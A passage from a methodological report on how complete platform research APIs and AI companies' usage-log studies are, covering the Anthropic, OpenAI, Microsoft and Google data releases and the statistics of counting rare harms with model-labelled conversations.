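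| 1,000 | November 2024 | 88.55% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 97.53% |

The overall figure of 50% for Instagram is almost the same as the share of posts that would pass the 25,000-follower rule. Meta had lowered the minimum to 1,000 before Bekavac and Mayer searched the library, but they state that the older rule governed full data access for much of the study period. They could not determine how much of the loss each possible cause explained. The 50% is therefore best read as a measure of access under the old rule. The 97.53% does not measure access today either, because a post from an account with more than 100 followers may still be missing for some other reason.

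The research interfaces also omitted much of the data that platforms send to a user's browser with each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields, and Meta's research API supplied 100 of them (42%). For TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 comparison in which the API offered 17% as many fields as the website (32 versus 186). Many of the omitted fields may be of no interest, but the names of some Instagram fields suggest that they record moderation decisions, obstacles to sharing and the detection of AI-generated material. Without these fields, a researcher can't tell whether Instagram had limited a post's spread.

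These results are shares of the posts in two politically oriented feeds, not of all posts on TikTok and Instagram. Another user's feed might have lost much more or much less. Recommendation feeds also tend to show posts that are already reaching an audience, so accounts with few followers are probably more common on Instagram as a whole than in the feed studied, and a follower minimum would then exclude a larger share of all posts. Bekavac and Mayer add that platforms often moderate more strictly around elections, so losses may differ at other times.

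### Posts that disappeared

Bekavac and Mayer also used the TikTok test account to measure how quickly posts vanished, checking the recorded posts again on three dates. On 17 February 2025, 82.27% were still online, and on 4 March, 76.66% were. At each check, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays.

Deleted posts may explain most of TikTok's apparent shortfall. If fewer than 77% of the posts were online in early March, the API returned nearly all the available posts when it returned about 75% in the following months. Twitter's Academic API had shown the same pattern. TikTok's API did worse on the donated links, missing many public videos as well. The two tests used different videos, and TikTok may have changed the API between them.

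Political posts disappeared faster than others. At the last check, 53.57% of them were still online, compared with 79.15% of the rest. About 9.7% of the posts in the original feed were political. Among the surviving posts, the share would be:

(0.097 × 0.5357) / (0.097 × 0.5357 + 0.903 × 0.7915) = 6.8%

A researcher who collected every post still available in March would thus underestimate the political share of the feed by almost a third, even if the API worked correctly.

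The figures do not show whether TikTok removed the posts for breaking its rules or their creators deleted them or made them private, perhaps because the election was over. The "political" group may also be narrower than its name suggests. For TikTok, the AI model's instructions were to score support for one party, the Alternative for Germany, and to give a zero to posts that rejected it. If Bekavac and Mayer used those scores to define the political group, it consisted largely of posts favourable to that party, and other political posts may have remained available at a different rate.

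As in Twitter's archive, removals can hide much of the harmful material. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a platform's rules, and moderators remove 800 of them before a researcher collects the data. The researcher would find 200 harmful posts among the remaining 99,200, or 0.2%. This could be a good estimate of the harmful share still online, but 1% of the original posts were harmful, and some of the removed ones may have reached large audiences first.

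The interfaces add new content late, so they also miss posts that disappear in the meantime. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the API, and Entrena-Serrano and colleagues saw high failure rates for up to 72 hours. Meta may take up to four days to include posts from newly created accounts. The interfaces exclude livestreams altogether, as well as Instagram Stories, which normally vanish after a day.

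Researchers who collect a post before it is removed may still have to delete their copy. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns. Meta sends lists of posts that researchers must delete, and suspends access for those who don't comply. These rules protect people who have withdrawn something they said, but they also prevent a second team from checking a finding about removed posts against the original data.

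### The missing half of Facebook's American users

In September 2021, academics learned that Facebook had left about half of its American users out of data it gave them through Social Science One, a programme for sharing company data with researchers. The data covered web links that users had shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times. It included the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each link, along with details such as users' age, gender and political leaning.

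As in Anthropic's pilot, this was aggregate access: the academics received figures that Facebook had prepared from records they could not inspect.

The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data Facebook gave researchers on American users covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Researchers had used the data for two years in many studies of false and misleading information. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* says that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault when he compared the data with information on top posts that Facebook had released that August. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Engadget reported that Facebook told the researchers its data on other countries was accurate.

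In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much the faulty data had changed their earlier estimate of the share of Facebook clicks that went to fake news. For December 2018, the share was 10% in the original data and 7% in the corrected data. The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the users who were included.

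But even the corrected figure of 7% was far too high. In a representative panel run by the measurement company Nielsen, only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news. When Allen and colleagues restricted the panel to links that also appeared in Facebook's data, the share rose to 7%, which points to the 100-share minimum as the cause. People who saw fake news were more likely to share it publicly than people who saw other links, so fake news passed the minimum more often.

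The minimum therefore raised the estimate from 2.5% to 7%, and the missing users raised it from 7% to 10%. A rule that Facebook had disclosed from the start distorted the estimate more than the accidental loss of half the population. Both errors made Facebook look worse than it was, so the direction of an error can't be guessed from a company's interest in flattering data.

### Four mechanisms

The losses and errors in these studies have four causes: eligibility rules, removal before collection, stale values and unexplained omissions. Researchers can address the first three.

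Eligibility rules are the easiest to handle when a company publishes them, because researchers can narrow their conclusions to match. Excluding creators under 18 would have removed only 0.64% of the posts in Bekavac and Mayer's TikTok feed, a small loss except for research on minors. A change in the rules can also look like a change in users' behaviour. When Meta cut its follower minimum from 25,000 to 1,000, a researcher counting posts in the library could have mistaken the newly included posts from smaller accounts for an increase in posting.

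Researchers can account for posts removed before collection by recording posts as soon as they appear and checking later which ones survive. Bekavac and Mayer did this with their test accounts, but TikTok's research terms prohibit scraping, and Meta's prohibit automated collection outside its library. A researcher who accepts the terms to use either interface may therefore break them by testing whether its data are complete.

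Querying again later fixes counts that are merely out of date. TikTok warns that view and follower counts in its video data may lag by up to ten days, and Meta updates most view counts at least once a week, so a second query two weeks later should pick up the missing updates. However, the low view counts that Bai and Gu found were for videos at least 15 months old, so a ten-day lag could not have caused them. Finding the fault required comparing the counts with those on the website, because waiting longer would not have revealed it.

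Unexplained omissions are the hardest to correct for. Reweighting the remaining records helps only if they resemble the missing ones, and a researcher who doesn't know why records are missing has little basis for assuming that. The API also returns nothing for both omitted and deleted videos, so somebody has to open a video's page to tell which it is. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues set up a public dashboard that queries the API for ten missing videos every day. Most stayed unavailable through the API for the whole first month, although anyone could watch them on TikTok. Facebook's click data had no public page to check against, and the omission went unnoticed for two years.

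## How AI developers' usage logs reach outside researchers

Outside researchers have no public page against which to check AI developers' usage logs. Most of what they know about the logs comes from studies that the developers' staff designed, ran and published. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, three outside groups chose the questions instead. Anthropic believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

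### How Anthropic's pilot worked

The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for expertise its own team lacked. It also already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

The projects began in February 2026. Stanford studied how people divide tasks with Claude, Oxford studied how users feel during conversations and how that relates to Claude's behaviour, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. None of the projects was mainly about harm. Written agreements let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and material that could help people break its usage policies. The partners could otherwise publish any findings, including ones inconvenient for the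 company.

The groups used Anthropic Insights, the tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described under its earlier name. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", leaving out private details.
2. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, and groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters.
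3. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

The outside partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text and check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside partners could not do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

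After a legal and privacy review of the final questions, Anthropic ran them on its users' data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, and METR received results from about 250,000 in Claude Code, the coding tool. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026 and came from users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and anyone using Claude through its API, the interface for software developers. For METR, it sampled only Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It also chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after.

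Anthropic staff then read every cluster before passing it on. They shared most of the clusters that described misuse but held back descriptions of how users had got around the company's safeguards. They told the partners which clusters they had changed or removed and briefly explained why.

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
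| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only the open-ended questions. Oxford's also exclude one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters. In the Stanford study, the affected clusters were on average more than twice the size of a typical cluster. If the 4.28% applied to the whole sample, the affected clusters would contain about 10,700 conversations. Losing this data matters little when studying how people divide up work, but it would remove the most important evidence from a study of how users defeat Claude's safeguards.

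The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method. It also published the results exactly as the partners had received them. Other researchers can therefore reanalyse the clusters, but not the conversations.

The early findings include some prevalence claims. Stanford reported that more than half of the conversations involved people giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The finding covers individual users' accounts in one spring and relies on Claude to judge which tasks were consequential.

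Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive and has not decided how far to expand it. Researchers who want access can fill in a form describing what they would study. Computing costs are probably not the main obstacle. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would cost about $122, although a study with many questions would cost more.

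### What the pilot left unstated

Anthropic announced the main exclusions: business customers, API traffic and, for METR, people who had not opted in. It also described each sample as random. To judge what the samples represent, an outsider would still need several facts that Anthropic's appendix does not give:

- how many conversations and accounts were eligible, and how many each exclusion removed
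- whether the company selected conversations or accounts, and whether it limited the number from any one account
- how it treated deleted conversations and banned accounts
- the minimum cluster size, and how many conversations were in clusters that the software dropped or merged.

A researcher who doesn't know how many conversations were eligible for sampling can report a share but not a count. A harm found in 1 in 10,000 conversations would mean 5,000 cases among 50 million conversations and 50,000 among 500 million. The selection rule also matters, because "random" could mean that every conversation had the same chance of being selected or that every user did, and the two methods give different results if heavy users behave differently from other users.

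Privacy does not seem to be the reason for leaving out the selection rule. Anthropic's privacy threat model, which sets out the attacks its data releases must withstand, assumes that an attacker knows the whole method, including the criteria for selecting conversations, the products covered, how many conversations were drawn and how long sampling lasted. Traffic totals are more commercially sensitive. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it.

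### The privacy audit

Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or find some other breach, with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more.

It found none, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

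Requiring more users per cluster would protect users better but hide more of the rare harms. In a sample of 250,000, a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations should appear about 25 times. If each came from a different user and all fell into one cluster, the cluster would meet a minimum of 20 users but not a minimum of 50. Anthropic would need a sample at least twice as large for the cluster to reach 50 users.

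Multiple-choice questions partly get round this. Anthropic describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The software has suppressed the "high" category, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. The company does not treat such a deduction as a privacy harm unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation. An outsider could sometimes learn how common a suppressed category was, as long as the researchers had included it as an answer option.

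The audit tested only privacy. Imperial's researchers worked from the finished clusters, so they could not check whether the samples represented Claude's users.

### OpenAI's working paper and public dataset

OpenAI has published a study of ChatGPT and a dataset that anyone can download. OpenAI's economists and David Deming, an economist at Harvard, wrote the study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI put the study's size at 1.5 million conversations. The main sample was smaller, with about 1.1 million classified messages from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a catalogue of research in the field.

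Chatterji and colleagues drew their sample from logged-in adults on consumer plans who had not opted out of model training, and they excluded banned accounts. The sample, which they call representative, could represent eligible consumer use but not all use of ChatGPT.

The researchers could not compare usage across occupations, such as programming and management, from messages alone, so they linked ChatGPT users to employment data. They used a "data clean room", a secure system that lets people analyse combined records without seeing them. It accepted only queries approved in advance and returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to the United Nations University (UNU). The 100-user minimum would hide results for any smaller group.

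The OpenAI Signals dataset began in February 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding product. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) release the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* under a licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt them with credit. Outside researchers can therefore publish work based on these figures, but they cannot run new analyses of the underlying messages.

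Signals also uses a different sampling rule from the 2025 study. That study took one random message from each sampled conversation, so a conversation with 50 messages counted the same as one with 5. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, so the longer conversation counts ten times as much on average. If emotional conversations tend to be long, they will make up a larger share of the Signals sample even if users' behaviour has not changed.

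The first data dictionary for Signals explains how OpenAI protects individual messages. It uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one message makes little difference to the results. One message can affect up to 21 of the published breakdowns, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. Its greatest combined effect, which determines how much noise is necessary, is:

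Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI can then reduce the noise, because leaving most messages out of the sample already gives some protection. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. At that volume, a monthly sample of 100,000 contains about one message in 780,000, and OpenAI's formulas give noise with a standard deviation of two or three messages per count. For a topic with 10,000 messages in the sample, chance variation from sampling is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 95 messages.

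Rounding hides more than the noise does. OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places, so a category with fewer than 50 of the 100,000 messages would appear as 0.000. The company has separately estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Signals would report these as zero, since they would make up only about 10 messages a month in the sample. The dictionary has no category for them anyway, as its topics are broad ones such as writing, technical help and self-expression.

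### Microsoft's and Google's studies

Microsoft and Google have published larger studies, but their own employees did the analysis. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5.5 million sessions of M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The researchers worked in what they call an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could read the conversations. Microsoft's privacy and compliance staff had to approve percentages before they left that environment, and every figure had to cover at least five users from five customer organisations.

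The study is valuable because it covers workplace accounts, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out. It excluded educational institutions and data that Microsoft keeps separate under its EU Data Boundary, so it provides little information about European workplaces.

For their main analysis of work activities, Counts and colleagues randomly sampled 15,000 conversations from each day of one week in February 2026. Without weighting, equal daily samples would overrepresent weekend use, because people probably use a work assistant less on weekends than on weekdays. The comparison of industries used only 5 to 11 companies in each, all with heavy and sustained use of Copilot, so it describes enthusiastic adopters rather than typical banks or manufacturers.

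The researchers also dropped any activity that made up less than 0.05% of the total, to avoid reporting false detections. That cutoff is sensible in a study of common office tasks, but in a study of harm it would exclude anything rarer than 1 in 2,000.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. The interactions came in roughly equal parts from the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine, and the Gemini API. The researchers weighted the three samples by each product's share of all interactions.

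The API sample contained only free use from outside the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, because Google did not have the content of other requests available for analysis. Across all three products, the researchers excluded queries shorter than 10 tokens (words or parts of words) and prompts that received no response, for example because they broke Google's usage policies. These records are mostly useless for a study of jobs, but the blocked prompts would be some of the most relevant for a study of misuse. The length cutoff could also exclude messages from people in distress, who may type fewer than 10 tokens.

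Google also discarded every cluster with fewer than 10 users. The final dataset has 550,407 clusters with an average of about 27 interactions each, so many clusters were probably close to the 10-user minimum. Iscenko and colleagues sampled more than 5 million interactions per product to make up for some of the loss. The final total implies that at least 346,000 of the sampled interactions were lost. Only a small internal team can use the dataset, although outside economists advised on the report and reviewed it.

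In November 2026, Google staff published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation. They analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with differential privacy and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They kept recreational clusters only if these matched social media trends already known from sources such as the press and blogs. The study can describe how people take part in known trends, but a harmful use of image generation that nobody had yet reported would probably not appear in it.

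| Arrangement | Who draws the sample | Main exclusions | What outsiders see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Insights pilot | Anthropic | Team, Enterprise and API users; Claude Code users who had not opted in | Cluster descriptions and counts for their own questions, after redaction | The partners, after limited review; others can analyse the released clusters |
| Chatterji and colleagues: ChatGPT study | OpenAI | Enterprise, under-18, logged-out, opted-out and banned users | A paper | OpenAI's economists and their academic co-author |
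| OpenAI: Signals | OpenAI | Enterprise, under-18, opted-out and banned users; deleted conversations | Downloadable monthly shares, with noise and rounding | Anyone |
| Counts and colleagues: M365 Copilot | Microsoft | Education customers; data under the EU Data Boundary | A paper | Microsoft staff, after internal approval of the figures |
| Iscenko and colleagues: ATLAS | Google | Paid API use and European API use; very short queries; prompts with no response | A report | Google staff |
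| Tucker-Ray and colleagues: Gemini images | Google | Unclear requests; recreational uses outside known trends; small clusters | A paper | Google staff |

All six rely on samples that the developers drew. Anthropic's partners had the most control over the questions, and users of Signals have the most freedom to publish.

### How far the comparison with platform APIs goes

The four causes of loss and error in platform data are eligibility rules, removal before collection, stale values and unexplained omissions. They apply to usage logs to different degrees.

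Eligibility rules work in much the same way. Every company publishes some of its exclusions, so researchers can limit their conclusions to the people who remain. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, compared with 27% of consumer ChatGPT use. If ChatGPT's enterprise customers resemble Copilot's, a sample that excludes enterprise accounts will seriously understate how much ChatGPT is used for work. Researchers could calculate how many posts TikTok's age rule removed from their feed because they could see the feed, but only the AI company can calculate what its rules remove from a sample of private conversations.

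OpenAI also leaves out deleted conversations and banned users, just as Twitter's archive lost deleted tweets and suspended accounts before researchers could collect them. Google excludes blocked prompts, which has a similar effect, although those prompts never received an answer that could have done harm.

Removals could even create a false trend. Suppose 1% of messages break the rules every month, and a company has banned the accounts behind 20% of those messages after one month and 60% after a year. A sample drawn today without the banned accounts would show 0.8% for last month and 0.4% for the same month last year, so misuse would seem to have doubled. Signals began with data up to 19 months old. Whether it has this problem depends on when OpenAI applied its exclusions, and its early methodology page did not specify this. Researchers were able to record TikTok posts early, which outsiders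 cannot do with other people's chats. But a developer could count the conversations it had removed and publish the number.

Stale values are much less of a problem here than with video view counts, because the text of a sent message normally stays the same. The results can still go out of date. Google's study covers two weeks in April and Microsoft's main analyses cover about a week in February, so neither can show how usage changes during university holidays. Signals is better here because it covers every month.

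Unexplained omissions are just as possible in usage logs, and harder to find. OpenAI draws its Signals sample from an internal table that is itself a sample, taken at a rate that has changed over time. It corrects for this by weighting each day's messages to match that day's true share of the month's traffic. The weights never exceed 1.5, so the correction is small. But it adjusts only for differences between days, so it would not have fixed the problem on Twitter, where the share of tweets captured changed from hour to hour. Nobody outside OpenAI can see whether its internal table has a similar fault.

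Researchers tested Twitter's archive by posting 3,400 tweets and searching for them. An outsider who tried this with Claude would find very few, if any, of the conversations they planted. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, it would select about 1 in 400, so only 8 or 9 of 3,400 planted conversations would enter the sample. The software might then drop them because their cluster was too small. Anthropic also reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. This protects users from people who might plant conversations to expose theirs, but it also rules out this kind of check.

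Research APIs return individual records, whereas these AI companies release summaries. The closest platform equivalent is therefore the click data that Facebook prepared for academics. That data left out links shared fewer than 100 times, which inflated the proportion of clicks that went to fake news. The minimum cluster sizes in AI studies could distort results in a similar way, by removing unusual conversations and making common ones look more common than they are.

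A researcher found the other fault in Facebook's data, the missing half of its American users, by comparing the data with something else the company had published. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's 2025 study with Signals in the same way, because the two overlap for about a year. A large difference that the new sampling rule could not explain would suggest a problem with the data. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data are sound, because both samples come from OpenAI's own logs and leave out many of the same users.

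## Counting harms when a model labels the conversations

A developer could draw a random sample from complete logs and still publish a wrong count of harmful conversations, because the model used to label the conversations makes errors. These errors distort the count most when the harm is rare.

### How a conversation ends up in a category

When researchers put an open-ended question to Anthropic Insights, the software groups Claude's written answers by similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups, putting each one in the group whose average is closest. Claude reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title for the whole group.

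In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, a WildChat user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Claude summarised the request, and the software put it in a group titled "Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life". The title describes the request fairly, but it is based on a selection of summaries, and outsiders see nothing closer to the conversation.

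The size of a group depends partly on chance. Anthropic warns that differences in Claude's wording can split one topic across several groups, and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

### What the 2024 tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude wrote to fit 20 known categories. The software put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set about subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers suspect that the test itself caused some of this drop, because Claude was evasive when writing these conversations and some of the categories overlapped.

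A model that labels 94% of conversations correctly can still badly miscount a rare category. Suppose the 20 categories were equally common, with about 974 conversations each, and the errors were spread evenly. Each category would lose about 58 of its own conversations and gain about 58 from the others, so its total would be correct. But a category with only 20 conversations would lose about one and, if as many were mislabeled into it as into the others, gain about 60, for a total of about 80, or four times the true count.

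Anthropic staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged by the company's safety tools. They judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. The staff and Claude each scored the conversations for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the rank correlation was 0.84. Claude therefore ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the staff did, but it may have used a different cutoff for what counts as harmful. A model that scored every conversation one point too high would rank them perfectly but flag too many as harmful.

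In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. The 2024 paper did not validate questions that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and the company says nobody should cite those figures to support such results. Many questions about harm require these judgements, such as whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion or a user became distressed.

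### Forced answers and alarming titles

According to the same guidance, a badly designed question can lead a model to report problems that do not exist. If researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where it behaved well. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier first to pick out the relevant conversations.

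Group titles can also overstate harm. Claude writes them under instructions to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That suits a safety team looking for abuse, which would rather check some harmless conversations than miss a dangerous one. But in a published count, the same preference can make ordinary legal guidance appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A title may describe the worst conversations in a group while the count beside it includes all of them.

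In the 2024 review of 5,904 assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the group they were in. Anthropic concludes that the groups can't support strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends using questions with fixed options to count harms, and using the open-ended groups to show what each category contains. Fixed options avoid errors in grouping and naming, but Claude can still misread a conversation.

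### Questions that worked on WildChat

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot tested its questions on WildChat. For each question, the team labelled 10 random conversations by hand and compared its labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the questions until the model matched every human label on the same conversations.

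Agreement on the conversations used to improve the wording is only weak evidence of agreement on other conversations. Even 10 new conversations would have been too few to test this, because a model that is right only 74% of the time has a 5% chance of labeling all 10 correctly.

The team next ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The score was 0.75 for the question about how consequential a task was. This test can reveal a question that gives nearly every conversation the same label, but it can't detect wrong labels, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

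Some of the partners' questions still worked poorly on Claude's traffic, where people ask for different things than they did in WildChat. WildChat came from a free service, and many of its users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A question about whether the user accepts the AI's suggestions might be easy to answer for a request like that but ambiguous for a long debugging session. Anthropic is looking for better ways for outside researchers to develop their questions in advance. Until it finds one, reviewers may notice categories that look absurd but could easily miss wrong ones that look plausible.

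### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Two rates describe how well a model labels conversations. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of harmful conversations, then:

observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part of the sum is the harmful conversations that the model flags correctly, and the second is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With p at 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the observed share is:

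0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089, or about 1.09%

In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the expected numbers would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 2,498 | 2,723 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 247,252 | 247,277 |
| Total | 250 | 249,750 | 250,000 |

The model flags nearly all the harmful conversations, but 92% of the conversations it flags are harmless, so the observed share of harmful conversations is almost 11 times the true share. The 95% confidence interval for sampling error would run from 1.05% to 1.13%, far above the true share of 0.1%.

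Labelling errors also distort trends. If the true share halved to 0.05%, the observed share would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%. If the true share stayed at 0.1% but a new version of the labelling model had a specificity of 98.9%, the observed share would rise to 1.19%, about as much as if the true share had doubled.

False positives are a problem for Pinterest when it uses AI models to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags false. They therefore write their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and they test the labels again whenever the model changes. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement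 can significantly change its mental health figures because the relevant conversations are so rare. It estimated that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could produce that figure even if there were no real cases.

Labeling errors distort estimates for common categories less than for rare ones. Shao and colleagues report that 49.7% of conversations contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. If the sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the true share would be 49.6%, because the two kinds of error would almost cancel out. But with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%, the true share would be 36%.

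If researchers know both rates, they can work backwards from the observed share to the true one:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports a correction of this kind. A model labelled 29.4% of 2,977 British police incident logs as containing evidence of mental ill health. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4% to 26.7%.

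The formula doesn't help when a model flags nothing, because it can't give an estimate above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked automated agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one batch it flagged nothing. If a model with a sensitivity of 20% found no harm in 250,000 conversations, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 6 in 100,000 instead of 1.2.

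### Why the error rates must come from the same traffic

When a harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can badly distort the corrected prevalence. If an auditor used a specificity of 99.1% in the example when the true figure was 99%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.21%, about twice the true value. With a specificity of 98.9%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this shows that the error rates don't fit the data, but an auditor who got 0.21% would have no such sign of the error.

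Error rates measured elsewhere are often wrong by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare infected patients from a hospital clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, where borderline cases are more common, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity 92%. A model could likewise do well on conversations written to be plainly harmful or harmless and worse on real ones.

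Error rates also depend on what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. If the share of Dungeons & Dragons players rose, the classifiers' specificity would fall even though they had not changed.

An AI judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the replies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how well AI judges marked other models' answers to exam questions. The test scored each judge as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The correction formula divides by this score, so a low score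 magnifies any mistake in the error rates. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct the results for both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. A study of whether harm fell after a new version of Claude was released would therefore need separate error rates for conversations with each version.

### Which conversations people should read

A developer could measure these rates by having people read some of the conversations the model had labelled. A simple random sample would be inefficient. In the example, 1,000 random conversations would contain about one harmful one, too few to estimate the sensitivity. About 10 of the harmless ones would be wrongly flagged, which would put the false positive rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%.

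Reading 500 of the 2,723 flagged conversations would be far more useful. The readers would find about 41 harmful ones, which would imply that between 160 and 300 of all the flagged conversations were harmful, or 0.06% to 0.12% of the sample. Finding out how many the model missed is harder. Another 500 conversations, chosen at random from those it did not flag, would probably contain no harmful ones, but the model could still have missed almost 1,500.

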